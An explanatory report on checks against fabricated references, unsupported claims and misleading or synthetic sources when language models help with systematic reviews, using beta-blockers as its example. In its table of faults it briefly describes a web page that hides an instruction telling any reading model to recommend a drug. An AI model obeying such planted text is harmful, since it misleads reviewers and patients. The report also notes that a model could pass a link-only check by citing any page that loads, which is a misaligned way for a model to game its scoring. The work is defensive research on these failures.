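# Controls for hallucination, outdated sources, source conflict and synthetic data in AI-assisted evidence synthesis

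## How AI-assisted evidence synthesis works and where it can go wrong

Evidence synthesis means finding, judging and combining the studies that bear on a question, using a stated method. In its strictest form, the systematic review, a team sets its question and its rules for choosing studies in advance, tries to find every study that fits, and reports each step so that others can check it. Doctors, guideline panels, drug regulators and health insurers rely on the results.

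The largest organisation in this field is Cochrane, a non-profit network of researchers, practitioners and patients founded in 1993. Most of the procedure below comes from its handbook. A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. *Introduction*, the handbook's opening chapter (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), reports that a full review often takes more than two years from when the team publishes its plan. Reviewers have started to hand some of the work to language models largely because it takes so long.

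The running example here is whether patients whose heart function is preserved after a heart attack should take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heartbeat and reduce the heart's workload. Heart function is considered preserved when the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, is still normal, usually 50% or more. Doctors have prescribed beta-blockers after heart attacks for decades, but large recent trials have produced conflicting results on whether these patients benefit.

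### The steps of a review

The team first splits the question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). Here the population is adults with an ejection fraction of at least 50% who have had a heart attack. The intervention is a daily beta-blocker, the comparison is no beta-blocker, and the outcomes might be death, a second heart attack and admission to hospital with heart failure.

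The team then writes a protocol that fixes the methods before the work starts, because what reviewers already know about the evidence can influence which studies they include (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). A reviewer who knows that the favourable trials enrolled patients with an ejection fraction of 40% could decide, without dishonest intent, that 40% counts as preserved.

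The team then searches several databases and trial registers to find every eligible study. The Cochrane standards that Lasserson and colleagues reprint forbid limiting the search by language or publication status. If trials that found no benefit never reach a journal, searching only journals makes the drug look better than it is.

Reviewers screen records in two passes. They first read titles and abstracts and discard what is plainly irrelevant, then read the full text of the rest. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), for example, found 11,226 records in their database search for *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, and 7,841 remained after they removed duplicates. They kept 342 after the first pass and 208 after the second. Cochrane requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies, though a second person is only desirable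 for title and abstract screening.

Wrongly discarding a study is the worse mistake at this stage because nobody looks at it again, whereas wrongly keeping one adds some reading time. This is why sensitivity (or recall), the share of eligible studies that a screening tool keeps, matters so much.

Data extraction means copying the facts of each study onto a form, such as who the patients were, what dose they took and how many in each group died. Each study counts as one item, but it can produce a conference abstract, a main article and several follow-up papers. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) warn in *Collecting data* that these papers may have no authors in common and may give different numbers. A team that mistakes three papers from one study for three separate studies counts the same patients three times.

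The team also appraises each study by asking how much its design could have skewed the result. For randomised trials, which assign the drug at random, the tool that Li and colleagues describe covers five sources of bias: the randomisation itself, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, how researchers measured the outcome, and selective reporting of results.

Pooling, or meta-analysis, combines the numbers. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain that most methods are variations on a weighted average:

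pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

Yᵢ is the effect in study i and Wᵢ is its weight. In the common inverse-variance method, the weight is 1/SEᵢ², where SEᵢ is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the study's estimate is. Large trials have small standard errors, so they get more weight. The simplest version assumes that every trial estimates the same effect, while a random-effects version lets the true effect differ from trial to trial.

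An example with made-up numbers shows how one copying mistake can change a review's conclusion. Trial A finds a risk ratio of 0.80, meaning a fifth fewer deaths on beta-blockers, with a standard error of 0.10. Trial B finds a risk ratio of 1.00, meaning no difference, with a standard error of 0.05. (Reviewers pool ratios as logarithms, and the standard errors are on that scale.) The weights are 100 and 400, and the simplest method gives a pooled risk ratio of 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.04. The interval includes 1, so the two trials together do not establish a benefit. If a person or model miscopies Trial A's standard error as 0.05, both weights become 400, the pooled ratio drops to 0.89, and the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.96. The review would then report that beta-blockers save lives.

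Last, the team states how certain it is. Cochrane uses a scheme called GRADE, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out in detail. Each outcome gets one of four grades: high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers consider five things:

- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency between their results
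- indirectness, for instance because the studies enrolled a different kind of patient
- imprecision
- publication bias

Evidence is graded separately for each outcome, so one review can contain several grades. In a review of compression stockings on long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots was graded high, but the evidence that they reduce swelling was graded low, partly because the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn the stockings.

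### What language models do in a review

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is trained on a great deal of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis*, point out that an LLM's primary objective is to predict and generate text, not to identify and appraise all the relevant evidence. An LLM can therefore write a fluent paragraph about beta-blockers that no evidence supports. This is usually called hallucination, a term that covers both invented references, which have already appeared in government reports, and claims that a real source does not support. It helps to distinguish the two because they need different checks.

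In principle, an LLM can help with every step of evidence synthesis, including drafting search terms, screening abstracts, extracting data and writing the summary. Researchers have tested some of these uses far more than others. Of the 222 studies that Harasgama and colleagues gathered in early 2025, 137 dealt with screening titles and abstracts, 58 with data extraction and 42 with searching. Those counts include older machine-learning tools, some of which only sort abstracts by likely relevance and leave every decision to the reviewer. OpenAI's GPT models, including ChatGPT, appeared in 70 of the studies.

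More than half of the 222 studies came out in 2024, so stronger models have replaced most of the ones they tested. Their age does less to explain the limits of what they measured. Most reported technical scores such as sensitivity, only nine measured how much work was saved, and one used a randomised design. The literature has grown quickly since, and Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues cite a catalogue that held more than 1,000 studies by May 2026. However, they call the evidence highly fragmented, with different models and versions applied to different steps, often in small samples. They see promise in screening, removing duplicates and structured extraction. They are more cautious about work that needs interpretation, such as turning findings into recommendations, and do not think full automation is possible yet.

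In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents and the model then answers from them. Typically, the software splits a collection of papers into passages and stores them in an index. When a user asks about beta-blockers, for example, a search component finds the passages that best match the question, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. These citations help the reader check the answer, but it can still be wrong. The search may miss the decisive trial, or the passage may end just before a sentence that limits the finding. The model can also make a claim that the passage does not support.

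A deep research agent searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. It splits the user's question into smaller ones and uses each batch of results to decide what to look for next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the wider family of agentic systems, which plan their steps, use tools, inspect intermediate results and change course. The finished report can look much like a systematic review, but the procedure is usually different because the agent works out its search as it goes along and may leave no list of the records it rejected. Without such a list, nobody can tell what it missed. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, told The New Republic that AI tools create a false sense of a complete search when they cannot reach all the databases.

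### Eight faults

Eight faults can corrupt the answer to the beta-blocker question. The trials and papers in the right-hand column are imaginary.

| Fault | Definition | Effect on the beta-blocker answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated reference | A citation to a work or web page that never existed | The review cites a trial of 4,000 patients that nobody ran, and readers believe the evidence is larger than it is. |
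| Unsupported claim | A statement that its cited source, though real, does not bear out | A trial found fewer repeat heart attacks, and the review cites it for fewer deaths. |
| Superseded source | A genuine source that was right when written and no longer applies | A trial from before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery showed a benefit, and the review promises the same benefit to patients today. |
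| Retracted source | A publication that its journal has formally withdrawn | The journal withdrew a trial over unreliable data, and its patients still count in the pooled average. |
| Source conflict | At least one source supports a claim and at least one other contradicts it | One trial found a benefit and another found none, and the summary mentions only the first. |
| Missing context | Information needed for a correct answer that the system never found, cut off or lost in the summary | The summary reports a benefit and omits that the patients in that trial had weakened hearts. |
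| Misleading document | A document whose content or hidden text somebody made to push the synthesis towards a false conclusion | A web page about heart drugs hides an instruction telling any model that reads it to recommend beta-blockers. |
| Synthetic data | Data or studies that a model generated or a person invented, with no observation behind them | A well-written paper reports on patients who never existed, and the review pools it with real trials. |

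A model can miss context even when it accurately reports what it has read. Harasgama and colleagues write in the abstract of their review that two reviewers independently screened the citations, but in the methods section they describe one reviewer screening the titles and abstracts and another screening the full texts. A model that reads only the abstract would report a stricter procedure than the one in the methods section.

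A dead link is easy to mistake for an invented one because both lead to an error page. The page or paper behind a dead link did exist, though, and usually left traces, such as an archived copy, an entry in a library index or citations in other papers, so the remedy is to find a new address. An invented reference has no such history, and any claim that relies on it needs a real source or must be removed.

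A beta-blocker trial from the 1980s may still accurately describe the patients it enrolled. Whether its results apply today depends on what has changed since, such as the treatment such patients now receive alongside the drug. Faulty analysis is a separate problem, and it can occur in a source published last month. A rule that discards everything older than ten years would exclude old trials that still hold and fail to catch errors in recent sources.

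Confusing a false source with a conflicting one probably does the most harm, because the team should remove a false source but keep a conflicting one. Two genuine trials can disagree by chance, or because they enrolled different patients or gave different doses. Deeks and colleagues list measuring such conflict and looking for its causes among the advantages of meta-analysis. Disagreement alone is therefore poor evidence that a trial is false. A missing registration, the lack of any hospital record of the study, or impossible values in the patient data are better evidence because they don't depend on the direction of the result.

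### Controls

A control is a step written into the review's procedure that prevents, detects or corrects a specific fault. Replacing the model with a better one is not a control, because it changes the tool rather than the procedure. Cochrane's standards for conducting reviews include an example of each of the three types, though they do not use these labels.

A preventive control stops a fault from entering the review. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires reviewers to use a data collection form they have already tested. A required field for ejection fraction on the beta-blocker review's form would prevent one kind of missing context, because neither a person nor a model could complete the form without recording how well the patients' hearts were pumping.

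A detecting control finds a fault that has already occurred. Cochrane also requires reviewers to compare the size and direction of each effect in the review with the original report. A reviewer who did this for Trial A would see that its confidence interval was half as wide in the review as in the trial's own paper, and would find the miscopied standard error.

A correcting control fixes the fault. Two people must extract the outcome data independently, and Cochrane requires the team to define in advance how it will resolve their disagreements. For example, a third person might check the trial report to determine the correct figure. Without that rule, the team knows that one of the two numbers is wrong but may keep the one it prefers.

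Better models should reduce fabricated references and unsupported claims, since those arise when the model writes. Controls will still be needed, however, because retracted trials, superseded trials, conflicting results, misleading documents and synthetic data are in the literature before any model reads it. Even if a model copies every figure correctly from a fraudulent trial, a pooled average that includes those figures will still be wrong.

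A stronger model might detect more of these problems, for instance by finding that two papers report suspiciously similar patients, but it can only use the material it is given. A journal may post its retraction notice on a different page from the article, and a copy saved before the retraction carries no warning. Cochrane therefore requires reviewers to examine retraction statements and advises them to download the database fields containing these statements along with each citation. A model would need those fields too, even if it never misread a paper.

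## Fabricated references and how to catch them

Fabricated references are probably the easiest of the eight faults to check for, since a person without medical training can find out whether a trial report appeared in a journal. They have still appeared in documents that governments commissioned and published.

### Cases in official documents

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in late April 2026. At least six of the policy's 67 sources did not exist, according to the news site iAfrica. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

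The US "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, published in May 2025, had 522 footnotes. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (HealthDay, 2026) repeats The Washington Post's findings that at least 21 of the links were dead, though not necessarily because the references were fabricated, and that several of the cited studies did not exist. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) recounts that the Post also found "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations, in dozens of the footnotes. The marker is better evidence than the dead links that a model was involved.

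Researchers at a German public university counted 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one of the 2025 threat reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA later issued a revised version.

The consulting firm Deloitte admitted that generative AI had introduced errors into the references of a report for Australia's employment department, and it refunded part of the fee. iAfrica puts the refund at $290,000 out of $440,000, while Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, puts it at A$98,000. A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000 at the time, so iAfrica's refund figure may be the full fee in US dollars. A 526-page Deloitte healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also contained fake citations. iAfrica does not give the number of false references in either report.

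In the most recent case, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) temporarily barred the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on 19 August 2026 from implementing its new policy on teen pregnancy prevention grants. The grant notices required programmes to teach "body literacy" and cited seven articles in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked for all seven. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), she reported in a sworn declaration that two appeared to be made up and that three had real authors but had never appeared in the journals named. Nobody challenged the other two. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but, as *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* from the Croatian outlet 24sata points out, he did not find that the department had used AI. Whether AI was used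 makes little difference to a review team, because a reference that a person invented fails the same checks.

At least 9% of the South African references were false, and about 5% of the ENISA footnotes were incorrect. Both documents made the news because of their references, so they are weak evidence of the typical rate.

### Dead links and invented links

Deep research agents and chatbots with web search mostly cite web addresses. The largest test of those addresses is by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They define three terms:

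- A *non-resolving* address returns an error code (in the 400s or 500s) or fails to connect.
- A *stale* address is non-resolving, but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds a copy from some earlier date.
- A *hallucinated* address is non-resolving, and the archive holds no copy from any date.

Every non-resolving address is therefore either stale or hallucinated.

Rao and colleagues applied these definitions to two sets of answers. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with saved answers from 23 systems. They analysed ten of these systems, two deep research agents and eight models with search, all from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report 53,090 web addresses for DRBench, but their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger number probably includes systems they left out. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from experts in 32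 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 cited 168,021 addresses in their answers to those questions.

On DRBench, systems hallucinated 3.0% to 13.3% of the URLs they cited, and 5.4% to 18.5% did not resolve. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of both. It cited 113 URLs per question, so about 15 per report were hallucinated.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate web addresses more often than models with search, 10.7% against 4.8%. The numbers are right, but the conclusion depends on Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its addresses, which is below the average for the search models, so the results don't support a general claim about agents.

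The split between stale and hallucinated links hints at where a system gets them. About 65% of the broken links from OpenAI's agent were stale, which suggests that it found real pages through an out-of-date index. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, so all their broken links counted as hallucinated. This fits a model writing links from memory, although each of the four gave only 300 to 400 links and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect how they work.

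On ExpertQA, the share of links that did not resolve ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures include both dead pages and invented addresses. Medicine had the third-highest rate, at 10.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of medical links did not resolve, compared with 4.0% of links in mathematics. Some of the medical links probably failed because health organisations often move or withdraw pages when guidelines change.

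Newer models have replaced all of these, but they don't necessarily fabricate fewer references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) with their 2026 successors, all working without web access. The newer models cited far more, and the number of fake references per answer rose in every pair, even where the share of references that were fake did not. One possible explanation given in the paper is that developers now train models to search and cite, so a model without a search tool still cites but makes up the sources.

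### An automatic link checker

Rao and colleagues also built a checker, urlhealth, which is 83 lines of Python. It works on finished text from any model:

1. It asks the server for the page's header, or for the whole page if that fails.
2. If the server returns code 200, meaning the page is there, the checker labels the address live.
3. If the server returns code 404, meaning not found, the checker looks in the Wayback Machine. It labels the address dead if there is an archived copy and likely hallucinated if there is none.
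4. For any other code, or a failed connection, it labels the address unknown and leaves it for a person.

Three models then answered 435 ExpertQA questions with the checker as a tool, which let them test and replace their own links. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These are large improvements, but the GPT-5.1 figure seems too favorable. In the paper's table of outcomes, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses are either dead (0.6%) or likely hallucinated (1.8%). Counting both, the checker cut broken links roughly sevenfold, while the paper reports a 26-fold reduction. The experiment also scored only whether links worked, so a model could do well by replacing an invented address with any page that loads, even one that doesn't support the claim.

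How well the checker works depends on how the model responds to its warnings. In an early trial with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still broken. The model called the checker, got the warnings and proposed the same addresses again, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction. A team using a weak model would do better to have ordinary software remove or mark the flagged links.

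Between 10% and 20% of links were classified as unknown. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from their earlier, uncorrected ExpertQA answers in a real browser and found that 89% were live or behind a paywall or a block on automated visitors, while 11% were dead. Many of the blocks came from academic publishers, such as ScienceDirect and Oxford University Press, so a medical review will probably have more unknown links than most documents, and nearly all of them will be fine.

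### Which way gaps in the archive push the numbers

The Wayback Machine has not archived every web page. If a hospital published a page on beta-blockers and deleted it two years later, and the archive had no copy, the test would label the address hallucinated even though the page was real. Such gaps make the measured rate of hallucinated addresses too high.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, yet in their methods section they call their rate a lower bound because incomplete coverage can make invented addresses look stale. This reasoning is backwards, because an address counts as stale only if the archive holds a copy, so a missing copy can't make an invented address look stale.

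Their better argument for a lower bound is that they left out links they could not classify. Some of those are dead, and some of the dead ones may be invented. Their browser test suggests about 649 dead links among 29,384 addresses, or 2%, so leaving them out lowers the rate only slightly. How far the gaps raise it is unknown, because nobody has measured how many of the "hallucinated" pages once existed. The range of 3% to 13% is best read as an estimate that could be too high or too low. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reuses the test and sensibly advises reading the label as meaning that an address is likely, but not definitely, hallucinated.

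### Fakes with working links

A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real. Ansari classified 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

| Type | Number | What it looks like | How to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total fabrication | 66 | Title, authors and publication details are all invented | Search for the title |
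| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real and invented details together, such as real authors with a title they never wrote | Compare every detail with a single record |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working identifier that leads to a different paper | Open it and compare title and authors |
| Placeholder | 2 | "Firstname Lastname" as the author | Read it |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible title that fits the field but belongs to no paper | Search for the title |

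Ansari also gave each citation a secondary type, which added 29 with hijacked identifiers. So the links in about a third of the fakes would have led to genuine papers. Rao and colleagues claim that their link test catches all five types, but it would label a hijacked identifier "live".

The proportions may not hold elsewhere. One person did all the coding, and the papers come from one conference in one field. The set also contains only citations that GPTZero, a commercial checker, flagged and its staff then confirmed, so it leaves out any fakes that GPTZero missed.

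One of the nonexistent papers had also appeared in the reference list of an earlier preprint by other researchers, who later corrected the list. Ansari suspects that a model picked up the fake reference from its training data and repeated it. If so, an invented paper can accumulate citations, and a checker shouldn't accept a citation in another paper as evidence that the work exists.

### Matching references against databases

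Catching the harder types requires checking the whole reference against a database record. The software splits the reference into title, authors, journal, year and identifier, searches a database such as PubMed, Crossref or Semantic Scholar, and compares the parts with the closest record it finds. The identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article.

Searching for a reference by DOI leads straight to one record, but many references have no DOI. Any reference can be searched by title, but a real work looks fabricated if its title was misread or the database doesn't include it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of citation-checking tools, lists database coverage and real but unindexed works among their main limits.

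The tools also differ in how they combine the parts. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes one that computes a weighted score, with 60% for the title, 25% for the authors and 15% for the journal, and reports separately whether the year matches. A reference with a real title, the right journal and entirely invented authors scores about 0.75, so whether anyone notices the invented authors depends on the threshold the user sets.

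*CiteAudit*, by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter rule. Each part scores 1 if it agrees with the record and 0 if it does not, and the tool multiplies the scores:

result = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

If any part scores 0, the result is 0 and the tool labels the reference as fake. The rules vary by part so that the tool doesn't flag every small difference. The title must match word for word, apart from case and punctuation. Initials may replace first names, and author lists may be shortened. The year may differ by up to two, because a preprint often appears before the journal version.

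To save money, the tool works in stages. It first checks the references it has already verified, then searches the web, and searches scholarly databases only if the web search fails. It seems vulnerable to hijacked identifiers, because the prompt that Shi and colleagues print for the judging step includes title, authors, venue and year but no identifier, although their formula has one. It may also miss near-copies, because the first stage accepts anything sufficiently similar to a verified reference, so a fake that changes one word of a real title could pass.

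Shi and colleagues tested the tool on two sets. They made the first by altering real references: 2,500 fakes among 3,586 genuine ones. The second came from actual manuscripts and online records, with 467 fakes among 2,889 genuine references. They labelled a reference fake if an essential detail was wrong, even if the paper existed, which is broader than "never existed". The results for the second set were:

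| System | Fakes caught (of 467) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 2,889) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |

CiteAudit did much better than the rest, though its developers also built the test. They report that the general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain part of the gap.

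I would trust the results from the real set more than those from the artificial set. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the artificial set but almost half of those in the real set. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of wrongly flagged references fell from 94% in the artificial set to 26% in the real one. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets as strongly consistent, but they are not consistent for these two models. A team that chose GPT-5.2 based on the artificial set would not have expected it to flag so many genuine references in real use.

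### How many alarms are false

Even a checker as good as CiteAudit raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a review has 100 references, five of them fake, and the checker catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real references. On average, it flags 4.75 fakes (5 × 0.95) and 4.75 real references (95 × 0.05), so half of its alarms are false.

In general, if p is the share of references that are fake, d the share of fakes that the checker catches and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

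share of alarms that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

About 14% of the references in CiteAudit's real set were fake, and 75% of the references its checker flagged were fake. If only one reference in a hundred were fake, about 16% of those flagged by the same checker would be fake.

A team should therefore never let the software delete what it flags. Deleting a real trial of beta-blockers could change the pooled result, and the real sources flagged by mistake are probably the hardest to replace. Conference abstracts, trial register entries and regulators' reports are often missing from the big databases, and a Cochrane review has to look for them. Checking ten flagged references by hand takes little time. At these rates, the checker would also miss one fake in every 400 references, so a clean result is good evidence, but not proof, that all the references are real.

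Many references that can't be matched to a database are not fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched for references in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and 4.9% were unmatched after the first pass. Many of those were web pages and other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had misread. Correcting for both problems left 1.54% unmatched. The unmatched rate had been fairly steady until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, so the paper attributes the rise to invented references and treats the earlier level as the error rate of its method. This approach can estimate a trend across millions of references, but a review team can't use it to identify which of its own references are fake.

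For individual references, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, has a more useful procedure. The researchers found 239 references with no matching title and treated them only as possible fabrications. They removed those with a credible publication record, and a second reviewer searched for the rest in databases, on publishers' pages and on the open web. Running a second automatic check before these steps would save some work, but less than it would if the databases' gaps were independent, since an abstract missing from one database is often missing from the next.

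### Keeping the model from writing references

Teams can prevent many fabricated references by not letting the model write them. In a retrieval system with a fixed collection of papers, the software can number each document, have the model cite only the numbers, and fill in the references from its own records. The software can then reject any number that isn't on its list, but the model can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not support. Rao and colleagues note that a system which takes its sources only from a known collection cannot invent a web address. They suggest letting agents on the open web cite only pages they have visited, but they did not test this rule.

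## Claims and figures the source does not support

Even when every reference in a review is real, someone has to check each claim against its source, and a long report can contain more than a hundred claims.

### What counts as support

A cited passage *entails* a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. It *contradicts* the claim if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise it is *neutral*. The source supports the claim only if the cited passage entails it, which makes the claim faithful to the source but not necessarily true.

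Suppose an imaginary trial report contains the sentence "Patients on beta-blockers had fewer repeat heart attacks, but just as many of them died."

| Claim in the review, citing that sentence | Relation | What the team should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In this trial, patients on beta-blockers had fewer repeat heart attacks. | Entailed | Keep it |
| In this trial, fewer patients on beta-blockers died. | Contradicted | Correct it |
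| In this trial, fewer patients on beta-blockers went into hospital with heart failure. | Neutral | Find the passage that reports this outcome, or delete the claim |

Neutral passages, which neither support nor contradict a claim, are probably the hardest to notice because they cover the right drug and patients. Retrieval systems also tend to supply them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems choose passages by how closely their topic matches the claim. A passage about beta-blockers and deaths therefore ranks highly for "beta-blockers reduce deaths" whether the trial found fewer deaths, found no difference or studied something else.

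### Checking a text claim by claim

The standard control goes through the text in small pieces:

1. Split the text into single claims. "Beta-blockers reduced deaths and repeat heart attacks" contains two, and the source may support only one. Replace phrases like "these patients" with a description, so that each claim makes sense on its own.
2. Set aside sentences that need no source, such as introductions.
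3. Open the cited source and find every passage that bears on the claim.
4. Test whether those passages, taken together, entail the claim.
5. If they don't, repair the claim or delete it, then test the new wording.

Testing the passages together matters because a synthesis often combines sources. For example, "Two of the three trials found no benefit" doesn't follow from any single trial, so checking it against one source at a time will wrongly reject it.

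The safest repair is usually to narrow the claim until it matches the passage. Looking for a different source is riskier, because a system trying to support a sentence it has already written may find a paper that supports it and pass over those that don't. In a systematic review, the team has already chosen its studies by fixed rules, so if none of them supports a claim about their results, the team should delete the claim.

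### How often research agents fail the check

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. The set included 168 debate questions on contested issues and 135 research questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

Their software split each answer into statements and built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid recorded which sources the statement cited. The other recorded which sources supported it, according to a language model acting as judge. Two of their eight measures bear directly on support:

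citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
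| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Longer source lists didn't make the answers more reliable. YouChat's agent listed 57 sources per answer, never cited two thirds of them, and still left three quarters of its relevant statements without support. On the debate questions, all six systems presented only one side more than half the time.

The measurements are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Human labels for 100 of the same support judgements correlated with the judge's at 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The judge could answer only yes or no, so contradicted and neutral claims counted the same. It also tested each source separately, so a statement that relied on two sources together could be marked unsupported. The analysis excluded the roughly 15% of pages that were unavailable or behind a paywall,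 so a statement whose only support was in a paywalled journal probably counted as unsupported.

Some of the figures are also odd or inconsistent. GPT-5's agent scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures and 12.5% on a fourth, which is an odd coincidence across 303 questions. Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text. They report about 80,000 support judgements, but filling the grid for GPT-5's agent alone would take almost ten times that many. Rasheed and colleagues repeat the abstract's range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy "across systems", although GPT-5 with search scored 31.4%. The results are good evidence that research agents in 2025 often cited sources that did not support their statements, but weak evidence about which agent was best.

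### Where a claim loses its support

A deep research agent often consists of several agents working in sequence. In a typical design, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A claim can lose its support or its citation each time one agent hands material to the next. Comparing the finished report with the original pages shows that an error occurred, but not which handoff introduced it.

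Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a method in August 2026 for finding the place. It compares what each agent wrote with the material that this agent received. For every sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) works through four tests:

1. It copies out, word for word, every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't entail the sentence, the error is a *hallucination*.
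2. It drops the passages that arrived without a citation. If the rest no longer entail the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer entail it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

A sentence that passes all four tests is correct. For an excerpt that an agent copied verbatim, the only test is whether the full page supports it. An excerpt that fails is labeled *snippet missing context*.

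The labels are useful because each kind of error needs a different repair. Suppose the orchestrator writes that beta-blockers cut deaths by a fifth. If that figure appears nowhere in its notes, the sentence must be deleted. If the figure is in a note that has no source, somebody must find out where the note came from. If the note cites Trial A and the orchestrator dropped the citation, software can restore it.

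The method traces an error in the finished report backwards, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence passes the tests, it moves back to the agent that supplied the passage, and continues until it finds an error or reaches the original page. Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three leading open-source systems, using 20 research questions. Citation recall here means the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite.

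| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation problems, where the agent had material to support the sentence but lost track of its source. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and its orchestrator repeatedly cited real pages for invented statistics.

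Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output. When AI-Q's searcher summarised several documents at once, 62.0% of its sentences had an error. This supports having a model fill in a separate form for each trial before it writes about all of them.

The share of errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high, because the search stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the failure only to the orchestrator. The judge also makes mistakes. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

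Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when they replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the web pages, and to 69.6% when they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. They describe the gains as substantial, but the standard errors of these figures are 3.2 to 4.1 points, so gains of about 5 points could be due to chance. There is somewhat better evidence that excerpts make citations more accurate, since citation precision (roughly the share of citations that support their sentence) rose from 87.6% to 94.1%.

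### Audit trails and the cost of checking

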